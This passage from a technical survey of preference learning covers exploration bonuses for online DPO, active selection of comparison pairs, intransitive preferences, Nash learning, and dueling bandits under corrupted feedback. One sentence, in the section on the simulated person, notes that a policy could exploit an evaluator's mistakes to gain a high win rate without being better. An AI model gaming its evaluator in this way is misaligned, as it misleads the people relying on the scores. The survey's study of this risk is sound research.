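Extra training pairs are one likely cause. A reward-model-free method learns only from the pairs that people have compared, whereas the reward model supplies three more pairs for each choice. The result also fits Shi and colleagues' argument that preferences are harder to represent with a policy than with a reward model of the same size. In their tests, online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model, whereas here the reward model used the whole 9-billion-parameter network.

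The paper doesn't specify which direct methods the team tried, so a better one might close the gap. Several recent methods add exploration to online DPO.

### Exploration bonuses

Online DPO usually compares two random responses from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with only two possible responses. If the initial policy almost never writes the better one, online DPO may miss it for as many as ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. This limit is about 6 rounds for β = 0.05 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01.

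Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss + α × log π(response from the initial policy)

Training lowers the loss, so this term makes the policy less likely to repeat what the initial policy would write. Other responses become more likely, and people get to compare them. XPO also changes the pairs, matching one response from the current policy with one from the initial policy. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, likewise find that pairing a new policy with an older one balances exploration and exploitation. (They call their algorithm model-free because it learns the value of actions, but it assumes a reward function.)

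XPO's guarantee removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but the error bound still contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at its ends. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses this factor. It also explains that bonuses like XPO's make the policy try responses with uncertain rewards by overestimating those rewards.

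Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, dispute part of that explanation. In the usual theory, the bonus grows with the reward the best policy can earn. But adding the same constant to every reward also increases the bonus, without changing the predicted comparisons or the best policy. They proved that, with the standard KL penalty, this bonus doesn't change the resulting policies. Practical versions such as XPO's encourage exploration only because they depart from the theory.

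Li and colleagues designed three bonuses that avoid the problem and compared them with earlier ones over three rounds of online DPO. A reward model supplied the labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model:

| Method | Mistral model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| The three new bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

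Each earlier bonus helped one model and hurt the other, apart from a negligible gain for VPO on Mistral. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, XPO scored 29.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test, compared with 27.3% for DPO without the bonus. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift such scores by three or four points, which is more than any gain here.

The benefit was clearer when good responses were rare. Li and colleagues collected 12,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts, then trained the model on them using an automatic checker instead of a judge. On three mathematics tests, the model solved an average of 57% of problems within 16 attempts after ordinary DPO and 62% to 63% after training with the new bonuses.

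Directed exploration can't replace a bonus in such cases, because it chooses only among responses that the policy has already written. If the policy writes a good response once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of 16-response sets will contain one. A combined method could use a bonus to widen the range of responses and an ensemble to choose among them.

### Choosing questions for DPO

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses uncertain pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the uncertainty formula from neural dueling bandits to the language model itself. The formula depends on how much DPO's implicit reward changes with each weight, and the method picks the pair least like those already labelled.

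A language model has billions of weights, so the method calculates the changes for a small set of added weights and compresses them to about 8,000 numbers. It also rescales each response's numbers to the same overall size, because short responses tend to produce larger changes and the method would otherwise favour them. The guarantee applies to a very wide network of a simpler kind, although Lin and colleagues argue that it extends to language models.

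ActiveDPO reports better results than earlier selection methods on several models and datasets. It argues against using a separate reward model because different language models need different data, and because a more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. Asghari and colleagues' results count against this argument but don't include a direct comparison with ActiveDPO.

A compromise is to add a reward model to DPO. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with uncertainty estimates to choose which pairs to label, by Thompson sampling. DPO then trains the policy on these labelled pairs and on further pairs that the reward model labels itself. On a summarisation task, this method needed fewer labels than XPO or the selection rule that Oh and colleagues later tested, with all three using DPO for training. Some of that reduction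 may come from the extra pairs rather than from the choice of which pairs to label.

### The simulated person

The simulated person in Asghari and colleagues' experiments is itself a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model from 2024, and trained on real human choices. It gives each response a reward, then samples its choice using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the Gemma reward model also fits. A utility function can therefore represent every preference in the experiment.

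This would favour utility-based methods over utility-free ones, but the paper doesn't report separate results for any utility-free method. It less obviously favours a reward model over DPO, since DPO relies on the same formula. The simulator's design may also give the reward model an advantage, because both score finished responses using a language model with an added output layer, while a policy has to express the same preferences one token at a time.

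Asghari and colleagues respond that Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than Gemma, so its choices may be as hard for Gemma to model as a person's. The difference in size makes the utility function harder to learn, but the answers still come from one consistent set of rewards. A group of human raters may disagree about what makes a response good, and the ensemble could misclassify their disagreement as uncertainty that more questions would resolve.

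The same simulator also evaluates the final policies, so a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would get a high win rate without being better, as happened with the weakest judge in Oh and colleagues' study. Separate human judges or benchmarks that don't depend on the simulator would provide a stronger test.

Needing fewer labels would make a human trial cheaper. Yan and colleagues paid 36 cents per judgment of search results. At that rate, 20,000 choices would cost about $7,200, compared with $72,000 for the 200,000 offline choices. Long chatbot responses would probably cost more to judge.

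## Cycles, errors and hostile answers

Every simulated choice in Asghari and colleagues' experiment came from a single utility function. Real answers may form cycles, contain mistakes, come from someone who wants to mislead the system, or change over time. Utility-free methods assume less about the answers, but whether that makes them more robust depends on which of these problems occurs.

### When preferences form a cycle

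Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit sets the utilities so that each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If people compare every pair equally often, each option wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall. Equal utilities match those totals, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce the error.

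A preference matrix can hold all three win rates correctly, but it doesn't settle what to choose. There is no Condorcet winner, so RUCB eventually rules out every option as champion and then picks champions at random. Researchers have proposed other definitions of the best option:

- The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options.
- The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the others.
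- The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half of its duels against any single option.

They can disagree when the cycle is uneven:

| | against A | against B | against C | Options beaten | Borda score | Share in the von Neumann lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 | 57% × ½ = 29% |
| **B** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 14% |
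| **C** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 | 57% |

All three options tie under Copeland's rule. A wins under Borda because it beats B so often, but the lottery gives the largest share to C, which beats A. In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin in the duel between the other two.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options, and showed that every preference matrix has one. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Duplicating an option can change the Copeland winner. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, adding an exact copy of A means that C beats two options while the others beat one each, so C becomes the only Copeland winner. The von Neumann lottery divides A's share between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of B and C unchanged.

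Zoghi and colleagues' search rankers nearly always included a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues used 136 other rankers and simulated people browsing a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as they added rankers. However, in more than a million sampled matrices, no lottery needed more than five rankers, and most needed one or three.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms for each target:

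| Target | Algorithm | How it chooses duels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland winner | Copeland Confidence Bound | A possible winner against the rival most likely to disprove it | Regret of K² + K log T |
| Borda ranking | Active Ranking | Each option against random opponents | Duels proportional to the sum of 1/gap², with a logarithmic factor |
| Von Neumann winner | Sparse Sparring | Two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other | Regret of √(*s*T) plus a constant, for a lottery over *s* options |

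Each bound uses its own definition of success, so the bounds aren't directly comparable. For Borda ranking, assuming the Bradley-Terry model would reduce the number of duels by at most a logarithmic factor, so doing without a utility function makes little difference there. The large reductions in earlier cases came from features that linked the options.

### Nash learning for language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applied the von Neumann winner to language models. Its utility-free method trains a preference model, which predicts the chance that a person prefers one response to another, and then looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing players can do better by changing strategy alone.

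Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats these steps:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent.
3. Use the preference model to estimate the first response's chance of winning, then subtract one half and a penalty for moving away from the reference.
4. Make the first response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

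Nash learning and RLHF give different results in the even cycle. If the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, RLHF and DPO both leave it unchanged because the three answers have equal utilities. A rival that always answers C would beat that policy 64% of the time. With a small enough penalty, Nash learning moves the policy close to one third for each answer, which no rival can beat by much.

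Munos and colleagues also give an example in which one group of people prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B, with no other preferences. If the first group makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward always answers A. If the shares become 34%, 33% and 33%, it always answers B. The Nash policy stays within about a percentage point of equal shares in both cases. RLHF's usual penalty would make the switch from A to B less abrupt. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the first population would lead to 38% A, 29% B and 33% C.

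Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained against an opponent mostly like itself beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The win rate was 48.9% for a policy trained against an exact copy of itself and 14.8% for one trained only against the starting model. They say that the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't establish that it is better than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models. The experiment also didn't test whether the preferences contained cycles. Later work includes a new algorithm, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), and an extension to diffusion models in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

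### A wrong winner without a cycle

Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner. But with one duel per pair, A averages 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 wins and B averages 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48. Because a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data matches these totals, it ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 67% of the time. Without C, the fit would rank A first.

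*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that standard RLHF effectively follows the Borda rule, which ranks answers by total wins. The result requires a flexible reward function. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward that is a weighted sum of features can't implement the Borda rule, so its ranking may differ.

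These win rates could come from 100 people, of whom 50 rank the options A, B, C, one ranks them A, C, B, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 51 people and the last choice of 49, while B is the last choice of only one. B is the better choice if one option has to serve everyone and people mind getting their last choice more than getting their second. A is better if the majority should decide, or if its supporters care much more about the difference than its opponents do, but comparisons can't measure how much people care.

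Choosing B also adds only 0.01 per round to the usual measure of regret. A utility-free method would need on the order of 10,000 duels to show that A is ahead. The case against the Borda rule is stronger when the majority is larger. In an example from *Jackpot!*, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

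*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF and Nash learning both find the Condorcet winner when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. When it isn't, RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner that Nash learning finds.

The ranking also depends on how often people compare each pair. In the example with A, B and C, the fit ranks A first only if people compare B with C less than about one forty-seventh as often as each of the other pairs. Changing the weights in the loss could have the same effect without new data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the ranking agrees with pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent order. A utility function can therefore rank A first, although it still can't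 reproduce all three win rates.

### How often people's preferences are intransitive

A cycle is the simplest violation of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, people made three comparisons in each of two series about health. Each series produced 98 sets of answers, and 6.1% of the sets in one series and 8.1% in the other formed a cycle. Random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time.

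Even these cycles may result from mistakes. If someone has a consistent ranking but gets each comparison wrong with probability *e*, three comparisons form a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of about 9% would produce cycles 8% of the time.

*Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* asked about 250 people to compare motives, with "equally" as a possible answer. It found transitivity violations in 178 of 2,223 sets of three comparisons (8%), and about a third of the participants had at least one. The same people violated transitivity 2.6% of the time when ordering by age, height and weight, where a correct order exists. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students had an average violation rate of 4%. About 60% of them had no violations, but one had a rate of 55%. A review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*,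 also describes violations as relatively scarce.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent, as Munos and colleagues' example suggests. These studies of individuals therefore don't show how often cycles occur in the pooled labels used to train language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a more general model on cycles among chatbot answers, but the researchers constructed those cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents cycles in people's preferences over chatbot answers as a hypothesis.

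Language models' choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as the result of mixing several consistent orderings. Its model recovers the separate orderings from the combined answers, so a mixture of utility functions may account for cycles that a single one cannot.

### Mistakes and manipulation in duels

Random mistakes don't favour either approach much. If people give the opposite answer in 20% of duels, an option that should win 70% wins 62%. Every margin shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners stay the same. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data also keeps its ranking, because the order of total wins doesn't change. The system needs about 2.8 times as many duels to reach the same confidence, or 25 times as many if 40% of the answers are wrong.

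*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) tested both error rates on ten options whose win rates came from utilities. Its algorithm, Versatile-DB, had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and double Thompson sampling, but all the algorithms did much worse when there were mistakes.

Versatile-DB runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, which normally chooses one option and receives a numerical reward. Each copy picks an option, the two options duel, and the copy whose option loses receives a penalty. Each copy's results depend on what the other picks, so they can shift even when people's preferences stay fixed. The underlying algorithm therefore has to handle both random and adversarial results, which lets Versatile-DB handle both too.

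With K options and T rounds, the algorithm's expected regret against the best single option over the whole run is at most 4√(KT) + 1, for any sequence of preference matrices. For ten options and a million rounds, that is about 12,600. If preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner beats every rival 60% of the time, the bound falls to about 6,100 and grows only logarithmically with further rounds. Users don't need to specify which case applies.

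An adversary who corrupts some of the results adds at most 2C to the second bound. C is the number of the best option's possible results that the adversary reverses, counted over all rivals and rounds. The corresponding term for an earlier method by Agarwal and colleagues was K²C divided by the smallest margin. In the same example, this is 1,000 per unit of C, ignoring constants, compared with 2 for Versatile-DB.

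Regret also depends on how the best option is defined. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) measured regret against the option with the highest total Borda score while preferences changed arbitrarily. Their algorithm's regret bound is about 171,000 for ten options and a million rounds. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, regret must grow in proportion to K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. Two strong options may differ only in how they do against weak ones, so the algorithm has to keep showing weak options to tell the strong ones apart.

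### Hostile answers to a fitted utility function

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, studied the corresponding problem for utilities that are weighted sums of *d* features. Their adversary is stronger than Agarwal and colleagues' because it sees the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse that answer.

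The algorithm protects itself by giving less weight to answers about unfamiliar differences:

weight = min(1, α / uncertainty)

In the earlier car example, the uncertainty was 0.1 for engine size after 100 duels and 0.5 for fuel type after 4. With α = 0.1, a new answer about engine size has full weight, while one about fuel type has a weight of 0.2. The lower weight reduces the damage from a false answer about fuel type, but the system also learns less from an honest one.

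If the adversary reverses C answers, regret grows as (*d*√T + *d*C)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns utilities into win probabilities. Di and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every such curve, apart from logarithmic factors. For 20 features and utilities between −1 and 1, the corruption term, *d*C/κ, is about 190 per reversed answer, ignoring constants. This figure is not directly comparable with Versatile-DB's 2, because the adversaries differ and the regret is in utilities instead of win probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry curve, a second algorithm removes κ from the main term but not from the corruption term, because the adversary can reverse answers where the curve is flat.

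The user also has to set a tolerance for reversed answers in advance. With a million rounds, a tolerance of about 1,000 leaves the growth rate of regret unchanged. If the adversary exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee offers no protection, because it allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) similarly divides regret into a part due to uncertain decisions and a part due to corrupted answers. Di and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover neural reward models, because it assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features.

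Which approach is easier to manipulate depends on the target. Fitted utilities can use honest answers elsewhere to outweigh a false one, while utility-free methods limit how far a false answer's effect spreads. If A has beaten B in 21 of 30 duels, reversing seven of A's wins makes B appear stronger, so A no longer looks like a Condorcet winner even if it beats all 98 other options. A Bradley-Terry fit to 30 duels for every pair would hardly change, because those seven answers are among 2,970 involving A. But if only four duels have tested fuel type and all favoured hybrids, reversing three of them would change the predicted effect of fuel type for every car in the catalogue.

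### When preferences change

Most of these methods give old and new answers equal weight. If A won 70 of its first 100 duels with B and then starts losing 70% of them, B needs about another 100 duels to draw level. In the Bayesian example of the cautious and hurried drivers, each new answer in favour of speed likewise cancels one earlier answer in favour of caution. In constraint methods for choosing products, however, an old answer permanently rules out some weights.

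Dueling bandits may also stop making the comparisons that would reveal a change. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, RUCB compares them about once every 780 rounds at round 10,000 and once every 78,000 rounds at round one million. If B becomes better, RUCB may keep comparing A with itself until it next compares A with B.

The adversarial algorithm by Saha and colleagues keeps testing every option. With ten options and a million planned rounds, it picks any given option for each of its two choices at least once every 350 rounds on average. But it adds up scores from the whole run, so an option that has led for half the run can keep its lead long after people stop preferring it. Their regret bound doesn't measure this delay, because it compares the algorithm with one fixed option. Saha and Gaillard mention that Gupta and Saha used the two-copy approach to obtain bounds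 for changing preferences.

A utility function can adapt faster when one change affects many options. If a buyer starts to prefer small engines, any duel between cars with different engines helps correct the same weight, while a preference matrix has to relearn each pair separately. The matrix does better when a software update slows one laptop and the catalogue doesn't record it. Only that laptop's win rates need to change, but a model based on features would lower its estimates for similar laptops too.

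Either approach can give less weight to old answers. If each new answer about a pair multiplies the weight of the earlier ones by 0.99, B catches up with A after about 69 duels, however long the earlier record was. But the standard error of the estimated win rate stays at about three percentage points, so the system can never reliably distinguish 51% from 49%.

### Robustness without a reward model

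Removing the reward model gives much less protection than removing the utility function. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so with a flexible enough policy it also ranks B above A in the example without a cycle. DPO avoids errors from a weak reward class but not those from a weak policy class.

An explicit model can also describe how answers go wrong. Merker and colleagues' attention values, for instance, let a robot account for a person who considered only one feature. A table of wins would record that person's choice as an ordinary preference. The table works better when the model's list of attributes is incomplete, as with the noisy keyboard.
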